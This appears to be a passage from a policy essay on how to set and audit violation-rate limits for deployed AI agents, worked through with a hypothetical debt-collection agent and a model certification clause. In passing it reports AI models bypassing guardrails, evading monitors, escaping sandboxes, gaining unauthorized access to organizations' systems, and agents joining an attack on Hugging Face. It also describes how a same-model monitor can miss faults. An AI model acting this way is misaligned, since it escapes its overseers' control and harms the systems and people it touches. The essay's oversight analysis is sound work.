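Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models and ten sets of test questions in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similarly two models write by how much space a compression program saves when it stores their answers together. They then measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer, beyond chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. A buyer who wants models that fail together less often could therefore do better by testing how differently they behave than by picking two brands, although even the most different pairs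 chose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

Shared errors matter to an agency that uses one copy of the collection agent to check another's letters. Suppose the first copy writes 1 unlawful letter in 1,000, and the second misses 1 unlawful letter in 10 in tests with planted errors. If their errors were independent, 1 letter in 10,000 would be unlawful and get through. But if the second copy misses 7 in 10 of the unlawful letters the first one writes, 7 in 10,000 would get through. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the first copy's letters by the miss rate on planted errors, which gives 7 here and 1 for an independent checker. He recommends measuring this ratio again after every change of model, since an update can alter it.

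### Whether one fix for every copy makes up for it

A developer could reply that sameness is also an advantage, because one update corrects a fault shared by 1,000 copies of an agent, whereas someone would have to find and correct 1,000 different bad habits in 1,000 human collectors. Ron and colleagues' results give this some support, because most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions their programs had to check. Similarity also helped in Ross and colleagues' simulated market as long as the models had accurate information, with prices moving closer to the true value as the models' share of trading grew.

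The value of a single fix depends on how quickly the developer makes it. In the volatile deployment's bad month, the agent commits about 670 violations a day. If the developer stops it after three days, the total is 2,000 instead of 20,000, and the average over 1,000 months falls to 2 a month, compared with 20 for the steady deployment. On these numbers, the developer is right that the volatile deployment is safer. But if a trigger came once in 100 months instead of once in 1,000, the volatile deployment would average 20 violations a month even with a three-day fix, the same as the steady one.

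Whether three days is realistic depends on who is watching. Each agency would see less than one violation a day, which is easy to miss. A developer with access to all the logs would see the daily count jump from 0 to 670, but only if its monitor can recognize the violations. If the monitor is another copy of the model, and the trigger is a law missing from the model's training data, the monitor will approve every call, and the problem won't be fixed until a debtor's lawyer notices it. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner, even though OpenAI was running all of them.

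A single fix also doesn't reach every copy for every kind of trigger:

| Trigger | What someone has to change | Whether one fix is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The model version | Yes, if the vendor runs all the copies |
| Change in the law | The agent's instructions or training | Yes, once someone notices the change |
| Reused prompt | The instructions at 400 agencies | Only if the vendor can override them |
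| Malicious text | The text, or how the model responds to it | Removing one text leaves the model open to the next |
| Coordination | The channel that the copies use | Yes, until they find another channel |

The fix is itself an update, sent through the same channel as the faulty one, so a hurried correction could cause a new fault at all 1,000 agencies. The certificate doesn't cover the corrected version, so the agencies would have to choose between an agent with a known fault and one without a certificate. The fix also can't recall letters that debtors have already received.

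So the reply works for a developer who runs all the copies, monitors them with something other than the same model, and can go back to an earlier version within a day or two. It is weak for an open-weight model that each agency runs on its own computers, because the developer can't force anyone to install the fix.

### What correlated errors show about unlawful conduct

None of these studies measured violations of law. Begin and colleagues counted wrong answers to trivia questions, Ross and colleagues studied trades, and Ron and colleagues looked for bugs. If the correlation of 0.68 carried over to the collection agent, then when one copy broke the law in some situation, another copy in exactly the same situation would have about a 68% chance of breaking it too. For a different company's model, the chance would be about 40%.

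There are good reasons to doubt those numbers. The models in Begin and colleagues' comparison of training stages were wrong on 22% to 46% of the questions, so ρ, a correlation for these common errors, may not apply to rare violations. Each question had only one wrong answer, so two mistaken agents always made the same mistake, whereas an agent handling an account can go wrong in many ways. The questions about misconceptions may also have exaggerated the similarity, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge, but an agent can know a rule and still break it because of its instructions or its goal.

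The Hugging Face incident is better evidence about conduct, since over 90% of the agents that encountered the attack in progress joined in, and many of them recognized that it was wrong. But it is a single incident in an unusual test. Cohen and colleagues note that Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, also during cybersecurity tests. This might mean different companies' models respond alike when a test goes wrong, or only that both companies run similar tests.

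Researchers could measure the correlation between failures by testing copies of one agent, and agents from several companies, on the same legal scenarios and recording which scenarios each agent fails. This would show how much safety an agency gains from a second model, but not how often shared triggers occur. That frequency matters because even copies that always respond identically will rarely break the law together if they rarely meet the same trigger.

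An auditor can at least create the traps on purpose, by giving 1,000 copies of the collection agent a changed law, a popular prompt template or a misleading legal website and counting the unlawful actions. If the website makes 1% of actions unlawful, a month in which every copy consulted it would bring 20,000 violations, the figure needed to set a cap on the worst month. The test can't show whether such a month comes once in 10 months or once in 1,000.

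## How deployment volume turns a small rate into many violations

A violation rate doesn't determine how many violations will happen. That also depends on volume, the number of units a deployment produces in a period:

expected violations = rate × volume.

The collection agent commits 1 violation per 100,000 actions and takes 2,000,000 actions a month, so it averages 20 violations a month. Suppose the vendor also sells it to other businesses that chase unpaid bills, and it grows from 1,000 users to 1,000,000. If the new users run it as much as the old ones, it will take 2 billion actions and average 20,000 violations a month, at the same rate and under the same certificate. These averages are the same whether the violations come steadily or in bursts.

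If a regulator wanted no more than the original 20 violations a month, the rate would have to fall as fast as the volume grew. The last column uses the rule of three, so the actions have to be independent:

| Users | Actions per month | Violations per month at 1 per 100,000 | Rate that keeps the total at 20 | Clean actions needed to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 million | 20 | 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 |
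| 10,000 | 20 million | 200 | 1 per 1 million | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 200 million | 2,000 | 1 per 10 million | 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2 billion | 20,000 | 1 per 100 million | 300 million |

Reading 300 million actions at ten seconds each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. An automated monitor could do most of the reading, but if it wrongly flagged 1 lawful action in 10,000, people would still have to check 30,000 false alarms. And if it missed half of all violations, the clean sample would have to double to 600 million actions.

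In every row, the clean sample equals four and a half days of that deployment's work. A vendor could therefore gather the evidence by launching the agent at full size, but if the rate were still 1 per 100,000, the agent would commit about 3,000 violations in that time.

Volume also makes the total more predictable. If violations are independent, a vendor that averages 20 a month will usually have between 12 and 29, while one that averages 20,000 will usually have between about 19,700 and 20,300. The second vendor doesn't know which letters will be unlawful, but it knows almost exactly how many will be, so it would have difficulty calling next month's 20,000 violations unforeseeable accidents.

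### The chance of at least one violation

For very serious violations, a certifier may care most about whether any will happen at all. If violations are independent, the probability of at least one has the same form as the share of agencies affected over time:

1 − e^(−rate × volume).

Suppose that once in a billion actions, the collection agent unlawfully publishes an agency's entire file of debtors' bank details:

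| | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected leaks per month | 0.002 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one in a month | 0.2% | 86% |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 2.4% | Almost 100% |

If a certifier withdrew the certificate after a single leak, the larger deployment would probably lose it in the first month, while the smaller one, using the same agent, would keep it for about 40 years on average. An outright ban on grave violations in effect limits their number to zero, which is harder for a larger deployment to comply with.

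It is easy to confuse the expected number of violations with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 1,000,000 queries a day, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful output. This averages one harmful output a day, but a footnote in the paper also treats the chance of at least one as approximately 1. That chance is 63%, so 37% of days would have none.

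### How much work agents do

Few companies publish how many actions their agents take. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, reports that they delivered 3.2 billion "agentic work units" in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year (May to July 2026), and 7.0 billion to date. CRN's *Salesforce Q1 FY2027 Earnings* says the company defines a unit as a discrete task, such as updating a record, triggering a workflow or making a decision. These are mostly actions by the definitions used for the collection agent. Salesforce's agents already complete about 1.1 billion units a month, about half as many as the collection agent would with 1,000,000 users. If they broke the law once in 100,000 units, they would commit 32,000 violations a quarter.

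Salesforce's quarterly total rose by 97% in one quarter. At that pace, a deployment would grow a thousandfold in a little over two and a half years. To keep the number of violations constant, the developer would have to halve the rate every three months.

For coding agents, the public figures mostly count users. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users for its agent Codex in early June. By mid-July, Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, together had more than 8 million, Dong Jing (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

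Work per user is also growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of Codex data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If a vendor had five times as many users and each user's agents took twice as many actions, the agents would commit ten times as many violations at the same rate per action.

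The next table multiplies some of these volumes by misbehavior rates from earlier sections. The rates come from other agents or other kinds of work, so the results illustrate scale and are not estimates of what happened.

| Volume | Published rate | Result if the rate carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 3.2 billion work units a quarter | Under 0.01% of completions (Anthropic, attempts to evade restrictions) | Up to 320,000 a quarter |
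| OpenAI, 8 million weekly users, assuming one task each | 0.063% of tasks (OpenAI, serious flags) | About 5,000 a week |
| Claude Code, 400,000 sessions that Anthropic studied | 1.9% of sessions (Transluce, severe monitor evasion in public data) | 7,600 sessions |
| The same 400,000 sessions | 0.0% of sessions (Transluce, the same behavior in its own data) | Fewer than 200 sessions |

One task per user per week is surely too low, and at ten tasks the second result would be 50,000 a week. The last two rows use the same volume but differ by a factor of at least 38, because the rate depends on whose sessions Transluce studied. The number of incidents would therefore be very uncertain even if we knew the volume exactly.

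### Incident totals at AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026). The models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, hijacking websites or trying to avoid monitors. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small percentage of misbehavior is enough to produce a total this large.

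The total includes incidents from real use and from tests where the company was trying to make the model misbehave. It counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the incidents are not known to have done any harm outside the companies.

A reader can't work out a rate from these figures. If there were 10,000 incidents in 900,000 test runs, the rate would be 1.1%, and if there were 90,000 in 200,000, it would be 45%. Both calculations assume that every incident came from a test. Mills does report one rate, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The model tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs. But Anthropic chose tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping, so this is a rate per opportunity. Multiplying it by all of the company's test runs would greatly overstate the number of escape attempts.

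To make the total useful, the companies would have to report tests and real use separately, each with its own denominator. The count from real use would matter most to the public, and the rate from tests would be more informative about the model.

### YouTube's share of rule-breaking views

YouTube, by contrast, has published a rate without a total. In April 2021, it began publishing its "violative view rate", the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube estimates this by having reviewers check a sample of viewed videos. For the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Three years earlier, it was between 0.63% and 0.72%.

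Critics objected that the percentage does not show the number of views. If people watched 5 billion videos a day, 0.17% would be 8.5 million rule-breaking views. The trend is also harder to interpret without the total. The share fell by about three quarters, but if the number of views had quadrupled over the same three years, people would have watched about as many rule-breaking videos as before.

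The percentage is reasonable to report because it describes what a typical viewer encounters, and YouTube can compare it over time while the site grows. But YouTube could also publish the total, since it knows how many views it has. A vendor that advertises a rate of 1 violation per 100,000 actions could do the same, since it knows how many actions its agent takes.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

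As a deployment grows, the agent also encounters new situations. Suppose 1 in 50 million actions involves a debtor with a legal status so unusual that the collection agent always gets it wrong. With 1,000 users, the agent meets such a case about once in two years. With 1,000,000 users, it meets 40 a month. An audit of 300,000 actions has only a 0.6% chance of including even one. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the general problem that developers may test a model on thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day.

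*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict these cases from small tests. For each query, the researchers measure the probability of a bad response, which can be above zero even if the model behaved well every time. They find that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The natural logarithms are about −9.2 and −6.9, so tenfold more queries bring the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries has a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst of 1,000,000 about 5%. In tests of whether a model would help make dangerous substances, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the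 worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which is doubtful if growth brings in new kinds of customers. They tested it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, about the same as the collection agent's growth from 1,000 users to 1,000,000.

Angell and colleagues study rare outputs, bad responses that a model gives only occasionally to the same query. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took each model's single most predictable answer, four of the five answered at most 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to between 18% and 74% for those four. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were both at 1.6% with one answer per request, but reached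 74% and 64% with 10,000. A comparison of two models can therefore depend on how often people will make the same request.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose an altered collection agent writes an unlawful letter 1 time in 10, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those letters. The original's estimated rate is then 1/10 × 1/10,000, or 1 per 100,000. An auditor who sampled 500 letters from the altered agent would have about 50 unlawful ones to study, while 500 from the original would almost certainly contain none.

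In tests by Angell and colleagues, the shortcut needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, with a larger advantage for rarer behavior. If a twentyfold saving carried over to the audit of 300 million actions, auditors would still have to check 15 million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have, and it was tested only on single answers. An agent's violation may take many steps, and each step would add uncertainty to the sampling weights.

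The collection agent's rate of 1 per 100,000 could come from rare inputs, rare outputs or both, and the expected number of violations would be the same either way. But if a few unusual situations cause all of them, the developer can look for those situations and fix them. If every ordinary letter carries a tiny risk, a filter that checks each letter before it goes out would probably help more.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

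Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an example of a threshold that regulators built backwards from the harm they would tolerate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out the steps in its guidance on large airplanes:

1. Historically, airplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, for operational and airframe-related reasons.
2. Failures of the airplane's systems caused about 10% of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause one serious accident per 10 million hours.
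3. An airplane has perhaps 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each one a limit of one per billion hours.

The guidance describes the number 100 as arbitrary. The limit of one catastrophic accident per billion hours applies to each kind of failure, so an airplane that only just met it for all 100 kinds would have a catastrophic accident every 10 million hours.

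The limit also has to make sense for a whole fleet. Regulators describe a failure that meets it as one that nobody expects to happen in the life of all airplanes of one type. If those airplanes fly 100 million hours in total, a failure with a rate of exactly one per billion hours has an expected count of 0.1 and about a 10% chance of ever happening. But if 100 different failures each have that rate, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is 10. In practice, most possible failures should be far rarer than the limit allows.

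A regulator could derive a threshold for the collection agent in the same way. It might tolerate 20 violations a month and expect 2 billion actions a month, which gives a limit of 1 violation per 100 million actions. Dividing that allowance equally among ten legal provisions would give each a limit of 1 per billion, and showing that the agent meets the limit for a single provision would take 3 billion actions without a violation of it. Aviation divides its allowance because engineers analyze each system separately. An auditor who can check the agent's actions against all ten provisions at once would do better to keep the single limit, which needs only a tenth of the evidence.

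The weak point in this derivation is the forecast of volume. If the agent takes ten times as many actions as expected, it can meet the limit on its violation rate and still commit ten times as many violations as the regulator meant to allow. The same problem arose in aviation in the 1990s. A US presidential commission warned in 1997 that if air traffic kept growing and the accident rate stayed flat, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. It called for cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. The commission assumed, probably correctly, that the public would react to the number of crashes rather than the rate per flight.

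### Whether to cap the rate or the count

The commission wanted a lower rate to hold down the count. A regulator of AI agents could instead cap the count directly, for example at 20 violations per vendor per month.

The argument for a count cap is that a rate cap lets total harm grow without limit. At 1 violation per 100,000 actions, the agent could commit 20,000 violations a month, or 2,000,000 if its volume grew another hundredfold, and still comply with its certificate. Regulators and courts can also put right only a limited number of violations, so an office that can investigate 20 unlawful threats a month would leave almost all of 20,000 uninvestigated.

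A defender of the rate cap could reply that no debtor is worse off because the agent has more users. If each user still deals with 100 debtors a month, the larger deployment reaches 100 million people, each with the same 1 in 5,000 chance of a violation. A count cap also limits useful growth. Suppose human collectors commit 3 violations per 100,000 comparable actions. If the agent handled 2 billion of those actions a month instead, violations would fall from 60,000 to 20,000. With a cap of 20 violations a month, the agent could handle only 2 million actions, and there would still be nearly 60,000 violations a month, almost all by humans.

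This reply depends on the agent replacing human work. Because agents are cheap, businesses may use them to pursue old and small debts that nobody used to collect, exposing people to a risk of unlawful threats that they didn't face before. In this example, the agent's violation rate is a third of the human rate, so total violations fall only if the agent takes fewer than three times as many actions as the humans it replaced. I don't know of any data on whether debt collection agents would stay below that limit, but software that makes messages nearly free has usually increased the number sent.

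Count caps have practical problems as well. A vendor near its limit could split into two companies, each with its own allowance of 20. A tiny vendor's agent could take 2,000 actions a month, break the law in 1% of them and stay within the cap. The regulator could set one cap for the whole industry, but it would have to divide the allowance among competitors and might have none left for newcomers.

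A cap on the rate and a cap on the total can work together, as they do in water regulation. American permits often limit both the concentration of a pollutant in a factory's wastewater and the total weight of the pollutant that the factory may discharge in a day. With only the concentration limit, a factory could comply by adding clean water, much as an agent can lower its rate by taking harmless actions. For a badly polluted river, regulators also work out the total load it can absorb and divide this among the sources. Unlawful threats have no natural equivalent of a river's capacity, so a regulator would have to choose the total on other grounds, such as the number of violations human collectors commit now.

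For ordinary violations, capping the rate seems better than capping the count, as long as the agent mostly replaces people who break the law more often than it does. When a single violation would be a disaster, the count matters more, because at a large enough volume a low rate only delays the disaster slightly.

A regulator could also let a vendor expand only after showing that its agent's violation rate is low enough for the larger volume. Suppose the regulator tolerates 20 violations a month and the vendor wants to grow from 2 million to 20 million actions a month. The vendor then has to show a rate of at most 1 per 1 million, which takes 3 million actions without a violation, or six weeks at the current volume. The next tenfold step also takes six weeks, because the volume and the evidence required both grow tenfold. Three steps would take the vendor from 1,000 users to 1,000,000 in about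 18 weeks.

The collection agent would fail at the first step because it would commit about 30 violations in those 3 million actions at its current rate. Its developer would have to make it far more reliable, and each new version would need its own evidence, so growth would take much longer than 18 weeks.

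## How to write the unit into a threshold

A regulator has to decide which violation rate it means before it can ask a vendor to prove a lower one. For the collection agent, "no worse than now" could mean at most 1 violation per 100,000 actions, 1 per 1,000 episodes or 20 a month. The agent could later meet one of these limits while breaking another.

### One unit or several

A limit in a single unit is easy to enforce. The limit on medication errors in nursing homes is one percentage, so an inspector can check it with one division and every home knows what it has to achieve. Buyers can also rank agents on a single figure. Extra limits make it harder for good agents to pass, since an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing all five. They don't make it easier for bad agents to pass, because an agent that exceeds any one limit has at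 most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit.

But a single accurate figure can be nearly useless. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-cancer app that advertises 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never reported it could score about as well. Likewise, if the collection agent broke the law at every one of its 20,000 monthly opportunities, 99% of its actions would still be lawful.

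Which unit to use depends on what the certificate is for:

| Purpose | Suitable unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Opportunity, in identical scenarios | How often opportunities arise in real work |
| Buying a service | Completed task | Who is harmed |
| Protecting individuals | Person affected, per year | How often the agent goes wrong, since one command can harm 500 people |
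| Limiting total harm | Month, for the whole deployment | Whether the agent breaks the law less often than the people it replaced |

An agency choosing a service can multiply violations per task by the number of tasks it expects to hand over. A debtor would instead want to know the chance of receiving an unlawful threat. For the collection agent, that chance is 1 in 5,000 a month, or about 1 in 420 for someone it pursues for a year.

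It seems best to set pass-or-fail limits in the few units that match the certificate's purposes, and to require the vendor to publish the counts anyone would need to calculate rates in other units. A long list of limits would fail too many good agents, and a single limit would encourage vendors to improve that number instead of the agent.

### Meeting a limit without better conduct

O'Keefe and colleagues list questions to ask about any AI benchmark, including whether its inputs represent real use and whether it is "gameable". Both questions also apply to denominators. A vendor may have an honest reason for each of the changes below, so a countermeasure has to work even when no one can prove the vendor meant to cheat.

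A vendor can lower its rate most easily by adding harmless actions, because it controls how its software divides and logs the work. Counting opportunities instead of actions removes that advantage, but the authority has to define an opportunity for every legal provision and keep the definitions up to date. The vendor can still pad the count. If an opportunity is any message that mentions the consequences of not paying, adding a stock sentence about consequences to 20,000 routine reminders doubles the opportunities and halves the rate, even though the letters become slightly more menacing. An authority could require the vendor to report opportunities per message and explain any jump, but someone would have to judge the explanations.

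Splitting work into more tasks or episodes lowers the violation rate per task and per episode. To prevent this, the authority can define tasks by their result and count everything the agent does for one agency in one day as a single episode. Each agency runs the agent about once per working day, so the daily count would undo the split. It would also penalize a large agency that ran the agent many times a day, because its episodes would be much longer than a small agency's.

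Merging accounts can lower the share of users affected. Suppose the month's 20 violations fall on 20 agencies, all franchises of one company, and the vendor moves the agencies into a single account. The share of accounts with a violation drops from 2% to 0.1%, because only 1 account in 981 is affected. Violations per account barely change, so publishing both figures would reveal the merger. The authority can also tie the definition of a user to something the vendor doesn't control, such as a state collection license. That works for debt collectors, but many businesses that chase their own unpaid bills have no license to count.

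Easy traffic is harder to deal with because the extra work is real. Suppose an agent commits 40 violations a month in 2,000,000 actions, twice a limit of 1 per 100,000. All 40 occur in its 200,000 letter-writing actions, and the other actions are bookkeeping. If the vendor signs up customers who need another 2,000,000 bookkeeping actions, the agent meets the limit with the same 40 violations. To prevent this, an auditor can measure each kind of work separately and combine the rates in a fixed mix, as demographers do when they compare death rates between countries with different age structures. With a reference mix of 10% letters and 90% bookkeeping, the rate is 2 per 100,000 both before and after the new customers arrive. But the auditor needs a good sample of each kind of work, and the reference mix goes out of date as customers find new uses for the agent.

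A vendor can also divide one deployment among several certified products. Ten products with 100 agencies each would all stay far below a limit on monthly violations that the combined deployment exceeds. Dividing also gives the vendor more chances to pass an audit. An agent just over the limit has a roughly 5% chance of passing one audit, but a 64% chance of passing at least one if the vendor submits it under 20 names. The authority should therefore make vendors register each audit before it starts, publish the failures, and add up violations across all products that a vendor and its affiliates sell on the same model. Adding up violations can hurt honest vendors, because one faulty product can use up the allowance of nine good ones.

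The products still need separate certificates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured deployment is properly controlled. It made this argument in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. A sensible approach would be to certify each product and count violations by model.

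### What current laws and schemes require

The EU's AI Act, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and AIUC's private certification scheme set no maximum violation rate for agents, so none of them specifies a denominator for one.

The AI Act comes closest. Its provisions on high-risk systems, reproduced in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, require testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, sets these thresholds. The Act also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues means the ability to perform the intended task, not the share of correct answers. Providers must list and justify the metrics they use, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by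 DATUREX, adds that the instructions for use should declare the expected performance.

A provider could comply by choosing violations per action, as long as it had an argument for that unit. In most cases it would also assess its own compliance. Because accuracy measures how well a system does its job, an agent that collects a lot of money through false threats might score well on it, though providers are also supposed to consider risks to people's rights. The collection agent probably isn't a high-risk system anyway, since the Act's list includes credit scoring but not debt collection.

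The technical standards that will support the Act don't fill the gap. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, has providers set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It treats risk as a combination of the severity and probability of harm. A probability needs a unit, such as per use or per year, which the provider would presumably choose too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to support procedural compliance and leave the difficult value judgments to providers.

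There is still time to change this. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. In Germany, public comment on the risk-management draft ran until November 11, 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that work on a separate accuracy standard began only in August. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reports that a quality-management standard has applied since October 14, but it concerns how a company organizes its work.

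Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards define the process and the evidence, while profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. The same split seems right for units, because an authority can define what counts as an opportunity for a violation in debt collection but not for AI agents in general.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, contains numerical thresholds, but they measure the size of a single incident, not how often incidents happen. The Act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft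 if a human did it, much like the definition of a violation used for certificates. The collection agent could send 20,000 false threats a month, each a separate incident, without coming near these thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents. Regulators will then have numerators, but they can't calculate a rate unless developers disclose how much their models are used.

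Levy and Perl found no numerical limit on risk in Chinese or US federal rules either. China's rules depend largely on whether a service can influence public opinion, which has little to do with how often it breaks other laws.

Private certification is more specific about testing. AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls and check for harmful, out-of-scope and invented outputs at least every three months. BSI, a standards company that audits for the scheme, examines governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The requirements in the July 2026 release set no maximum failure rate. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC says that the financial institution, not the assessor, should decide whether a deployment's risk is acceptable.

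The only performance figure in AIUC-1 is a 10% change in test results, given as an example of a change that should need formal approval. In tests of the collection agent, the share of episodes without a violation could fall from 99.9% to 90%, just under that figure, while the share with a violation rose a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. For rare violations, a trigger should use the violation rate, not the pass rate.

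One deployment gate approves an agent after it passes 95% of its simulations, but a simulation can contain any amount of work.

### A model clause for the collection agent

A sector profile for debt collection could include a clause like this one:

1. **Opportunities.** The agent breaks the law at no more than 2 in 1,000 opportunities, with 95% confidence. For false threats, an opportunity is any message to a debtor that contains a term on the authority's published list. The authority defines opportunities separately for each other provision.
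2. **Episodes.** No more than 5 in 1,000 episodes of up to 100 actions contain a violation, with 95% confidence. Subagents and same-day restarts belong to the original episode. The certificate doesn't cover longer episodes.
3. **Growth.** If the limit in item 1 would allow more than 60 violations at the current monthly volume, the vendor must certify a lower limit before adding users. The volume includes every product that the vendor and its affiliates sell on the same model.
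4. **Worst month.** The agent commits no more than 200 violations in any month. Before certification, the vendor shows in an unannounced drill that it can notice a fault and stop every copy before reaching this number. Exceeding it suspends the certificate.
5. **Published data.** Each month, the vendor publishes the number of actions, completed tasks, episodes, opportunities, agencies and debtors, and the median and maximum episode length. It also publishes the number of violations, the number of blocked attempts, and how many episodes, agencies and debtors had at least one violation.

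The first two limits are set above the agent's actual rates because an agent exactly at a limit has only about a 5% chance of passing. For item 1, an auditor could check all 20,000 opportunities in a trial month and pass the agent if it committed no more than 29 violations. At ten seconds each, the checks would take about 56 hours. Whole episodes take longer to read, so item 2 has a looser limit and a smaller sample of 1,600 episodes. The agent passes if no more than three of those episodes contain a violation. Both tests assume that violations are independent, so an auditor who found several in one episode or at one agency would need larger samples.

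Item 2 is partly a check on item 1. An auditor who reads whole episodes will find unlawful messages that contain none of the listed terms, and these messages show that the definition of an opportunity is too narrow.

### Applying the clause to the two deployments

The steady deployment, whose independent violations average 20 a month, has a 98% chance of passing the first test and a 92% chance of passing the second. A vendor may be annoyed by the one in ten chance of failing at least one test, but it can lower that chance by paying for a larger sample of episodes. Item 4 hardly matters here, since even the worst month in 1,000 has only about 36 violations.

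At 20,000 opportunities a month, item 1 allows 40 violations, so the vendor can grow by half before that number reaches 60. To serve 1,000,000 users, who would create 20 million opportunities a month, it would have to certify a limit of 3 violations per million opportunities. AIUC also lists a change of scale as a reason to reassess an agent, but doesn't say how large the change must be. Item 3 gives a number and lets a vendor grow as far as its evidence allows.

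The volatile deployment does better on the first two tests because an auditor would almost always see a perfect record, and might reasonably prefer it to the steady one. Only item 4 addresses its one bad month in 1,000. In that month the agent commits about 670 violations a day and reaches 200 in roughly seven hours, so a vendor that needs three days to notice a fault would fail the drill. If the vendor responds to a real fault as fast as the drill requires, the bad month has 200 violations instead of 20,000.

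The limits on tool use that AIUC-1 recommends, such as rate limits and transaction caps, would not help much in that month, because the agent takes its usual number of actions and 1% of them are unlawful. A more useful suggestion in AIUC's submission is to track how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse an agent's mistakes. The drill measures the time to detect and the time to contain.

The drill works only for faults that the vendor's monitor can recognize, so item 4 never takes effect if the trigger is a legal change the monitor doesn't know about. Item 1 also fails, because the authority's list of opportunities predates the new rule. Using the same testing firm and methods for every agent would make this worse, and AIUC itself warns that such concentration can produce "correlated false confidence". The authority should probably review its definitions whenever a relevant law changes.

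The clause also misses some problems in the steady deployment. If one agency accounted for all 20 violations, the agent would still pass item 1, and it would almost certainly pass item 2, because the auditor's sample would include only one or two of that agency's episodes. The published data would show that only one agency was affected, but the clause doesn't oblige anyone to respond. Requiring the vendor to investigate any agency with three or more violations in a month would fix this with few needless investigations, since three would rarely fall on one agency by chance. The auditor could also miss patterns such as the eighth call in a week, unless the authority defined an opportunity for them and the auditor checked the full call log.

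Items 4 and 5 both depend on the vendor to find and report violations. A vendor that monitors carefully will find more violations than one that doesn't, and may lose its certificate as a result. The authority can reduce the incentive to monitor less by reading its own random sample of messages each month and comparing the result with the vendor's figures. If the vendor reports 5 violations among 20,000 opportunities and the authority finds 4 in a sample of 2,000, the vendor is missing most violations.
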